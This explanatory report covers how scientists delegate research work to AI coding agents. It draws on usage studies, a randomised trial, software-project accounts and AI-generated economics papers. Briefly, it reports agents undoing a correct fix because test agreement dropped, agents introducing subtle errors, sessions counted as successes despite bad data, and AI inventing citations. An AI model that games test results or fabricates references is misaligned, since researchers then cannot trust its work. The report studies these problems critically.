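Before the agent opens the files, the researcher writes down the estimand, the main specification and a list of reasonable alternatives. The hypothesis will count as supported if the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate lies above zero and most of the alternatives also show a gain. The researcher registers this plan together with the prompt, and writes a few tests that the agent can run but cannot edit. For instance, each school must appear once per year, and no pupil may attend on more days than the school was open.

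The researcher also moves 20 randomly chosen districts to a folder that the agent cannot read. Suppose the agent then finds a gain of 2.0 days a year in the other 60, with a standard error of 0.6. With only 20 districts, the standard error will be about 1.0. Even if the true gain is 2.0 days, the held-out result has only about an even chance of being statistically significant, so requiring significance would reject many true findings. The researcher instead commits to running the final analysis once on the 20 held-out districts and publishing the estimate and its interval, whatever they are. The researcher runs this analysis after all the other checks, because fixing a bug discovered later would mean using the held-out data twice.

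Next, the researcher re-runs everything from the raw files of the 60 districts on another machine and compares each number in the report with the new output. The researcher then gives an agent from a different company the same files and the written plan, but not the first agent's code or results. If the two estimates differ, the researcher compares the intermediate tables to find where the analyses diverge. The cause may be a mistake or a choice that the plan left open.

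Bertran and colleagues tried a similar exercise with the red-card data. They gave agents one human team's written specification and allowed them to depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices that this specification left unwritten made little difference to the result.

The agent lists its decisions about the data and repeats the estimate, leaving out one decision at a time. The researcher spends the remaining time checking the work by hand, starting with the decisions that could change the answer most.

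| Decision | Change in the estimate without it | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Took adoption dates for three districts from scanned letters | −0.9 days | Reads the letters |
| Treated zero attendance as missing in 41 schools | −0.6 days | Asks the districts what zero means |
| Left out pupils who changed schools | +0.1 days | Looks at ten of them |
| Merged different spellings of school names | 0.0 days | Leaves it unless time remains |

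The first two decisions could account for much of the gain, so they deserve most of the afternoon. The list will omit any choice that the agent did not identify as a decision. To look for these omissions, the researcher sorts each important variable and inspects the highest and lowest values, along with some random rows. Random rows help find common errors but often miss rare ones. In the wage study, 1% of the rows contained a 9999, so a random sample of 20 rows had only an 18% chance of including one.

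## What researchers delegate and what they keep

In the school-lunch plan, the researcher chose the question, the main specification and the standard of success, and an agent cleaned the data and ran the estimation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of what scientists hand over in practice, based on the company's own usage records.

### Two studies of everyday use

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans in August and September 2026. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), 128,914 of these took place in Claude's general apps and 78,135 in Claude Code. A language model identified the sessions that involved scientific research and assigned each to one of 7,262 catalogued tasks.

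The table compares four of the study's eight categories with estimates of how scientists divide their research time. The figures come from 박's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
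|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked work on ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering. Scientists use Claude relatively little for either.

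Scientists don't necessarily choose to keep the tasks for which they rarely use Claude. Gathering data often means physical work, which Claude cannot do. Some scientists may prefer to develop their own ideas, while others may have tried Claude and found it weak. The language model that labelled the conversations may also have classified a discussion of a new hypothesis as data analysis. Scientists seem to hand over what AI does well. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings appeared about twice as often in Claude sessions as expected from the time estimates, and four times as often in Claude Code.

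*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed over half a million research messages from 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in a free research plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The shares were 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

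OpenAI also reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. This is compatible with Anthropic's 4.2% because OpenAI counted anyone who had sent at least three such messages, which is about 1% of the roughly 320 messages the average participant sent.

In most of these messages, the scientist supplied the initial question or idea. In about 35%, they gave ChatGPT a specific question to work on, and in another 36% they asked it to improve an existing idea. In 23%, they asked it to propose a research question. The remaining 6% fit none of these categories.

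Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The other two-thirds are harder to interpret, because a scientist who sends no further message may have accepted the answer, checked it against a textbook or given up on it.

许 (2026) summarises a *Nature* report in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. About 45% of the 251 survey respondents said that the time they spent checking or correcting the model's answers limited its value. More than a quarter of the scientists had used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. The research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik called that finding somewhat worrying. Some scientists are therefore delegating judgement that their colleagues expect referees to supply themselves.

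### Why the two pictures differ

The studies roughly agree about writing, which accounts for 32% of sessions in Claude's general apps and 27% of messages to OpenAI's products. They differ most on data analysis, partly because they count different things. Suppose a scientist sends a coding agent one message asking it to fit a model, which takes an hour, and then sends nine short messages in a separate session about the wording of an abstract. Writing would account for 90% of the messages but only half of the sessions.

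OpenAI also calculated each scientist's shares and then averaged them, while Anthropic counted all sessions together. If one person runs 90 analysis sessions and another runs 10 writing sessions, analysis makes up 90% of use by Anthropic's method and 50% by OpenAI's.

The studies also cover different tools and fields. OpenAI's data combine chat with Codex, so they separate coding agents from chat less clearly than Anthropic's do. Liao and colleagues compared seven fields in the natural sciences, engineering, computing and mathematics. Anthropic's sample also includes medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, but its Claude Code sessions come disproportionately from a few subjects. Computer science accounts for 32.7% of those sessions but 4.3% of the world's researchers.

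Both companies relied on automatic classification to protect scientists' privacy. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. The classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Many of the errors probably don't affect the table, because a wrong task can still belong to the right category. But even a low error rate can distort a small category. If the classifier mistakenly put 2% of all other sessions under ideas and hypotheses, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 4.2% in the table. OpenAI's researchers saw only the labels, never the messages, and critics told *Nature* that this kept them from checking the classification by hand.

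Neither sample represents scientists in general. OpenAI's participants had applied for free access to its best models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company received more than 13,000 applications and planned to choose the first group by lottery. A lottery makes the winners similar to the other applicants, but not to scientists who never applied. Anthropic's main sample leaves out scientists who use Claude through a university or company account. Each study observes only users of its company's products, so neither can estimate the share of their data analysis that scientists worldwide now give to AI.

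The companies also decide what to measure. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. As a trial, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its data.

Among the quantitative social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the share who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

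### Who decides what within a session

In a session labelled "data analysis", either the scientist or the agent may have chosen the regressions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes such decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Scientists were one of the larger occupational groups, but most users came from other professions.

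A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt. When the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, it took about eight.

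The boundary between planning and execution is less clear in research than in ordinary programming. For example, dropping pupils who changed schools changes whom the estimate describes, even though it looks like a detail of the code. A researcher can make every decision that looks like planning and still leave choices like this to the agent.

### What expertise adds

The same study rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. The rating depends on knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce.

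Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work that novices and experts bring. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and several other factors, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this is about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

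Users with more expertise also tended to get better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
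| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. A biologist who knows what the output should look like may therefore get more from a coding agent than a programmer who doesn't.

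Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. A model inferred both from the same transcript, using overlapping signs. For example, a user who asks Claude to verify its work looks more expert, and if a test then passes, it counts as evidence of success. A session can also count as a verified success even when the agent mistakes the placeholder value 9999 for a real wage.

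### Eight scientific software projects

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026) collects eight accounts of researchers using coding agents on scientific software, mostly in biology. In seven of the projects, the agents wrote most of the code, while the researchers spent most of their effort defining the task, setting up tests and working out why results differed.

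One team updated MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system's T cells are likely to encounter. The program depended on an ageing machine-learning library. In 2025 a team member tried to replace the library with help from an earlier agent, but gave up after a week with one component finished. In early 2026 the team had Claude Code and Codex take turns writing and reviewing the code. The agents changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

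The researchers decided how closely the new predictions had to match the old ones, and they brought in Codex when Claude Code alone could not remove some small numerical differences. The agents were good at making repetitive changes across many files, but they kept introducing subtle errors that took a lot of human questioning to find.

Another group used agents to rewrite STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches RNA sequences to their positions in a genome. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement with the original. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agents undid the fix. The researchers let the agents add diagnostic messages to the original program too, and traced single sequences through both until the two versions diverged. They also allowed the test results to get worse for a while. The new version eventually agreed with STAR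 on more than 99.8% of the test sequences.

Philip Ewels combined 15 quality-control tools into one program, RustQC. On one large dataset, it cut the total running time from 15 hours 34 minutes to under 15 minutes. The first version took days to build, but matching the original tools' output took another month. Ewels decided what the program should include and built the tests, but did not review the code line by line.

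James Ferguson's contribution to a data compression project was an idea that made decoding about 1.5 times as fast. The agent had concluded that the existing speed limit could not be beaten, but Ferguson had it try many variations, each of which took about an hour, and noticed that two of the three processing steps could run in gaps left by the third. Ferguson might never have tested the idea if each attempt had meant days of difficult programming.

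The eighth project needed almost no supervision after the first prompt. The task was to speed up a program that simulates DNA sequencing without changing a single byte of its output. The agent wrote its own tests and cut the running time by 31%. The researchers could delegate this much because the agent could check its output exactly against the original program's.

These accounts can't show how often such projects succeed. Li and colleagues gathered them after the work was done, did not reproduce most of the results, and relied largely on the contributors' own impressions of the effort saved. Li and the report's other lead author work at OpenAI.

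### Who looks after the code

An agent can produce a new version of a program in days, but users may depend on that version for ten years, and someone has to answer bug reports and keep it working as other software changes. MHCflurry's existing team released the new version as part of the original project, so the same people remained responsible for it. STAR's developers had stopped actively maintaining it, and scverse, an established community of scientific programmers, took responsibility for the rewrite. Several more people have since joined as maintainers.

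Ewels had rewritten FastQC, a widely used program for checking sequencing data, to run three times as fast, but Simon Andrews, FastQC's original author, did not want the rewrite to replace the official version. Ewels then used agents to bring the improvements into the official version, which became as fast as the rewrite. Ewels is now trying to make the separate rewrite unnecessary.

Without agreements of this kind, easy rewriting could make scientific software less reliable. Ten research groups could each produce a slightly different replacement for the same tool, and the few experts able to find subtle errors would have to divide their attention among all ten versions. Ferguson's group advises researchers not to build a tool unless they are prepared to maintain it.

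### What 17 scientists want from agents

Usage records show what people delegate but not what they would refuse to delegate. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about this and published the results in November 2026 as *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. They recruited the participants from a network built through earlier surveys, so the interviews show a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

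Many of the scientists welcomed help with repetitive administration, processing large datasets, writing code and documenting experimental procedures. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

Ai2 grouped the scientists' conditions for trusting an agent into five dimensions: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. For validation, several scientists compared AI answers with the original publications instead of relying on summaries. Privacy matters most to those who hold data on human participants, because an agent might open files it has no permission to use. Concerns about objectivity included tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Accountability means deciding who must verify a finding and take responsibility for it. Transparency means being able to see how the agent reached an answer and which sources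 it left out.

A correct answer can still fail on most of these. For example, if an agent accurately estimates the effect of school lunches but copies pupils' names to an outside service, the researcher has broken a promise to the schools.

Some of the scientists were excited by the progress AI might bring, while others had what Ai2 calls existential concern about what would remain for human scientists. One asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach students later.

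### Skill and training

Some experimental evidence supports the biologist's caution. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior developers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They completed two short programming tasks with Trio and then took a quiz about it. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the solution on request.

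The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. They finished about two minutes sooner, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (working out why code fails). This is worrying because people need the same skill to check AI-written code.

Developers who had the assistant write the code or repeatedly fix their errors mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more, about the same as the group without AI. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able and might have done well anyway. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to AI lowered comprehension on average, but much weaker evidence that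 asking for explanations prevents the loss.

The trial's result carries over only partly to research training. The trial tested what people remembered about one library shortly after using it, while a doctoral student has years to learn and can return to a confusing piece of code when it matters. A coding agent also does more of the work than the chat assistant in the trial, so students who delegate to one may learn even less. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to have larger effects.

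Forgetting the details of a software library may not matter much if an agent can always supply them. The greater danger is that students lose the chance to develop judgement about data. Someone who has cleaned a payroll file by hand has probably met a code like 9999 and will look for one in the next file. Nobody sets out to teach this, so a student who receives only cleaned tables may never learn it. Anthropic's results on expertise suggest that this kind of knowledge helps people direct an agent well.

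Agents clearly benefit researchers who can judge an analysis but lack the programming skills to write it. Ewels produced RustQC with little experience of Rust, its programming language, but had written the first version of the pipeline it was meant to serve. An ecologist who has counted birds for 20 years could have an agent write an analysis that once required a collaborator, and would notice an impossible count in the results. A first-year student could get the same code just as quickly but would be less likely to notice the error.

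The scientists Ai2 interviewed proposed training in using AI, and supervisors could combine it with some work by hand. In the school-lunch study, a student might clean the records of two districts without help, have an agent clean the same records, and then explain every difference between the resulting tables. The agent could then clean the other districts' records. This would take the student perhaps a week, and they would start the analysis knowing what the attendance files look like and where the agent tends to go wrong.

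## Whether faster steps produce more finished research

In the school-lunch study, an agent that cleans the attendance records of 78 districts might save the student several weeks. But the project also needs the districts' permission, a sensible comparison group, a written paper and a couple of referees willing to review it, and faster cleaning doesn't speed up any of these.

### How much one faster step can save

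Suppose a task takes up a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast. The whole project then becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast, a result that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The first term in the denominator is the work that stays the same, and the second is what remains of the work that got faster.

Anthropic estimates that data analysis takes 27.6% of scientists' research time. If analysis becomes three times as fast, total research time falls to 72.4% + 9.2% = 81.6% of the original, so a researcher can do about 23% more in the same time. But someone has to check the agent's work. If this added checking takes 5% of the original total, the gain drops to about 15%, and if it takes 18.4%, the gain disappears.

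| Change | Time needed, compared with before | Extra research in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis three times as fast | 81.6% | 23% |
| The same, with 5% of the old total spent on new checks | 86.6% | 15% |
| Analysis takes no time at all | 72.4% | 38% |
| Analysis and writing both three times as fast | 70.9% | 41% |

The 27.6% is an average, and projects vary widely. An economist working with existing survey data might spend 60% of a project on cleaning and analysis, and would gain 67% from the same threefold speed-up. A biologist waiting for mice to age would gain very little.

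The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same order, so it doesn't count the time they save by dropping an unworkable project early. With an agent, the student could analyse the records of two districts before asking the other 78 for theirs. If the files did not go back far enough, the project would end after a week instead of a year.

Researchers can also try things they would otherwise have dropped. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, made a calculation at least ten times faster in 496 and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. If a person needed a week for each article, the job would take almost 90 years.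 Nobody would have started it, so there is no old total with which to compare the new one. (A flagged discrepancy is also not necessarily an error in the article's findings.)

Agents let one researcher run several projects at once. If an analysis takes ten days by hand, and an agent takes four days and uses one day of the researcher's time, the agent shortens a single project by six days. But a researcher supervising four agents can finish four analyses in four days, ten times the rate by hand.

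That works only until the researcher's attention runs out. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. For people who run many agents, $f$ and $s$ are therefore better measured in hours of attention than in calendar days.

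### A randomised trial with 960 social scientists

Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran a randomised trial for Anthropic to test whether researchers with agents finish more work, which formulas and examples can't establish. Anthropic published the results in December 2026.

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment for which researchers began recruiting quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada in March. Of the 1,208 who qualified, 248 already used coding agents, and the researchers followed them separately. They randomly assigned 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code, worth about $200, and the remaining 560 to a control group. The researchers had registered their outcomes in advance, and about 80% of each group answered the final survey after six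 months.

| Outcome | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Used AI for analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Used AI for robustness checks | 39% | 28% |
| Paid for Claude Max after the free period | 31% | 14% |

The researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their papers scored no better on quality.

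This result doesn't rule out that coding agents lead to more papers. The interval just includes a 14% increase, as large as the increase in projects. Its width implies that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in papers only if the true rise was about 15% or more. A realistic effect could be much smaller. For example, if data analysis became three times as fast for a quarter of the group and stayed the same for everyone else, the formula gives an average gain of about 6%.

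Six months is also a short time for social science research. Most papers submitted by September probably came from projects already under way before March, and a project that began in May was only a few months old at the last survey. Free access covered only the first two months, and over two-thirds of the group did not pay to keep it, although some may have switched to another agent.

The fate of the extra projects is therefore still unknown. If they are as good as the others, the number of papers should eventually rise by about 14% too. But they may be weaker, because an agent makes it easy to start on an idea that a researcher would once have dismissed. Each project that survives will also need an introduction, several revisions and replies to referees, and researchers will have no more hours in the week to do this work.

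The trial understates the effect of agents because some of the control group also used AI. A third of the group used it for analysis, and one in seven later paid for Claude Max. Over the same months, regular use of coding agents doubled among the social scientists in the survey. The trial therefore compares researchers who got free access with researchers who could buy it, rather than comparing work with AI to work without it.

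The outcome measures also have weaknesses. Researchers reported their own projects, and they knew whether they had received Claude Code. "Starting a project" can mean anything from a funded data collection to an afternoon of running regressions, so people with the new tool may have counted more generously. Posted papers are harder to overcount.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six dimensions of quality. A model from the same company might favour prose that Claude helped to write, but that would have raised the scores of the group with free access, and that group scored no higher. The bigger problem is that a grader who sees only the paper can miss many flaws in the research. Luo and colleagues' model did no better than chance at spotting flawed AI research from the finished paper alone. The equal scores therefore don't show whether the analyses behind the papers became more or less reliable.

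Anthropic sells Claude Code, supplied the accounts and published the study, so it had an obvious interest in a different result. Because the team had registered the outcomes beforehand, it could not quietly replace papers with a more flattering measure. The disappointing finding on papers is therefore easier to believe than the encouraging one on projects.

The 248 early adopters started 24% more projects than the researchers who did not use agents, posted 27% more papers and scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on quality. Lyttelton and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to the agents, because people who take up a new tool early may have been more productive to begin with. Comparing users with non-users without random assignment, as a university would if it judged coding agents by its most enthusiastic users, could therefore overstate the agents' effect.

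### Where the saved hours go

Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and said they put most of that time back into research. The paper also draws on an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models.

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would allow about 21% more work, close to the 23% in the example above. But respondents estimated the seven hours themselves. Few people know how long a literature search would have taken without AI, and they can easily forget the half hour they spent on an answer that turned out to be useless. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

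Checking AI outputs takes up part of the time saved. Mihai Codreanu, a research economist at Google, told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If a scientist spends a quarter of the seven hours on checking, and that time was not already subtracted, 5.25 hours remain and the gain falls from 21% to 15%.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions. This shift could matter more than the time saved, since a scientist who saves a day a week and spends it on less ambitious work may not have gained anything.

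The results of the survey and the trial are reasonably consistent. In both, researchers do the early parts of a project faster and start more projects. Unlike the survey, the trial also had a control group and a count of finished papers, and that count had not clearly risen.

### More code, but not more software

Software companies adopted coding agents earlier than most scientists, and they keep detailed records of their work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses about 300 million records of coding, task management and meetings from 718 firms. It compares firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all of them would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

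After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are batches of changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. But the number of tasks and projects the firm completed did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether the tasks had become bigger, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change in the average predicted time.

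The extra code got held up in review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. An engineer with an agent could produce code faster, but a colleague still had to understand it before customers could use it.

A team with more code than it can read has to accept either delays or less careful reviews. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 software repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same happened in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Developers who worked with agents did somewhat more testing and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. Chen and Stratton found that reviews got slower, which may reflect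 differences between the firms they studied and Awan's repositories.

For research, less careful review is the likelier outcome. Software firms normally require someone to approve a change before release, but a researcher can put an estimate into a paper without anyone else reading the code. Only 2% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected mentioned asking another person to review the code. In *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) gave agents the test that their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. The agents scored 77–81%, but their code was complex and their reasons for analytical decisions were unclear. Agents produce such code quickly, but reviewing it takes a long time, and an economist under time pressure may skip the review.

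Google DeepMind has reported a similar gap in AI research. The company said AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

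The agents could have contributed even if the rate of progress stayed steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress might have slowed without them. Progress also depends on more than code, because training a large model occupies thousands of chips for as long as the calculation takes.

About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more optimistic. In an interview described in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if agents help the company release models sooner without pushing them above the trend. But the October finding included figures, while the interview gives an executive's judgement of the company's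 own products, so the earlier statement deserves more weight until Google publishes new measurements.

Finished work sometimes increases. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's sales staff closed more sales per person and that the company processed more contracts and wrote more code. They also followed individual employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. But employees chose when to adopt them, and some may have done so just as their workloads grew. Research also differs from contract work because a finding has to be true, whereas a contract is finished once the parties sign it.

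### Experiments that cannot be hurried

In much of science, physical work is the slow stage. Suppose a laboratory can run eight experiments a year, and its researchers used to think of ten hypotheses worth testing in that time. With an agent they think of 40, but they can still test only eight, so the backlog grows by 32 a year instead of two. The agent makes the laboratory more productive only if those eight hypotheses are better than the ones it would have tested otherwise, which depends on how well someone can rank the 40 without running experiments.

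In an extreme case from materials science, Google DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified 380,000 of them as stable. Experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2%, according to *AI当"科研搭子"，你真的放心吗？* (Guangming Daily, 2026), an article on Chinese scientists' use of AI. In the article, the computer scientist Li Guojie complains that AI produces masses of plausible hypotheses, most of which cannot be verified, and that laboratories waste resources on low-priority ones. A long list may still help a chemist looking for a battery material, as long as everyone understands that the materials on it may not exist.

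Robots can take over some laboratory work, though they can't make cells divide faster. Guangming Daily describes a platform at Peking University that carries out more than 120 steps, from a finger-prick blood sample to cultivated stem cells, and has cut experimental error from as much as 10% to below 1%. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

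Google DeepMind wants governments to open public research facilities to scientists with computational predictions to test, for example by renting out bench space, and to invest in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of such laboratories. Google DeepMind has an interest in this expansion, since its agents produce hypotheses that the facilities would test. Its argument holds for good ideas from any source, but a handful of successes like the liver fibrosis study can't show whether agents' ideas deserve scarce laboratory time ahead of scientists' own.

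### A thousand papers from Zurich

Policy evaluation needs no laboratory, and much of its data is public. Most of the world's policies are never rigorously evaluated, so cheap studies could be very useful. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott set up the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project at the University of Zurich to find out whether AI can produce such studies from start to finish.

The APE project generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. Claude Code does most of the work on these papers, according to *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), and other models write referee reports. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was comparing the papers with articles from leading economics journals. It read two papers at a time without being told which one came from AI, and the project swapped their order to offset any preference for the first.

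A referee who spent one day on each would need four working years to read them all properly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, say that the cost of skilled labour ruled this out. They therefore listed the errors that a policy evaluation can contain and measured how many of them different models detect. The first "reasoning" models, about 18 months earlier, detected around 30%. By February 2026 the best models detected five in six, and in July one model detected 99%. The price of detecting half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

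The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error each. Detection gets worse when a paper contains several errors, and the models' confidence is a poor guide to when a person should check.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on the 1,000 papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes these figures from an article in *The Economist*. For comparison, the magazine had a company, Refine, examine 100 randomly chosen papers that five top journals had accepted in 2026. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

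*The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. A person checked the serious errors flagged in the journal papers, which probably removed some false alarms, and the two teams may have defined severe errors differently. The journal papers had also passed referees who reject most submissions, while APE's 1,000 include everything it produced. Economists' first drafts would be a fairer comparison, and more than one in ten of them would surely contain severe errors. Even so, these differences probably don't fully explain the gap between 84% and 10%.

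A better verifier could separate out the useful papers in such a collection, but it would have to be very accurate. Suppose 840 of 1,000 papers have a severe error, and a verifier catches 90% of those and never flags a sound paper. It passes 160 sound papers and 84 flawed ones, so about a third of the papers it passes are flawed. If it catches 99%, only about eight flawed papers get through, or about 5% of those that pass.

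Papers may also be correct but not worth reading. A researcher who went through nearly all of the more than 200 APE papers then public told Guangming Daily that very few of the topics deserved further work and that most were at the level of a beginning graduate student. Standard checks were often missing or done only as a formality. One comparison of APE papers with published ones, which *The Economist* also cites, found that they differed mostly in the ideas, not the execution.

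Newer models have not clearly closed that gap. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the crowd literature support and the capabilities of autonomous research agents*, used 981 AI papers and 41 human ones to examine whether agents do better on well-studied subjects. An AI referee gave the AI papers higher marks in fields with a large existing literature, while the human papers scored about the same regardless of field. This is a problem for APE, because the case for mass production is strongest for policies nobody has evaluated before. Agents are probably best at studying topics such as minimum wages, where so much research exists that another paper is least needed. An agent might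 still do well with a familiar policy in a country nobody has studied, since it could borrow the method from studies elsewhere.

### More papers for the same referees

When researchers submit more papers, they also have more to review. If 1,000 researchers each submit one paper a year and every paper needs three reports, each researcher has to write an average of three reports. If they each submit two papers, the average rises to six. At five hours per report, the extra reviewing would take each researcher 15 hours a year, and agents would have to save more than that for the researcher to gain time overall.

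While the trial was still running, Anthropic warned that coding agents could worsen congestion in the scholarly record. Some of the added burden already shows in reference lists. Guangming Daily cites an audit of 2.5 million papers which found that AI had invented almost 150,000 references on four large paper repositories in 2025. Even correct work can cause a related problem in mathematics. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them.

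AI can also take over some of the refereeing. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had models reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. According to the article that Cowen quotes, the discrepancies were due about equally to the AI and to the original researchers, and with better models the researchers were responsible for a larger share. A journal could run such a check on every submission so that its referees don't have to check the calculations themselves.

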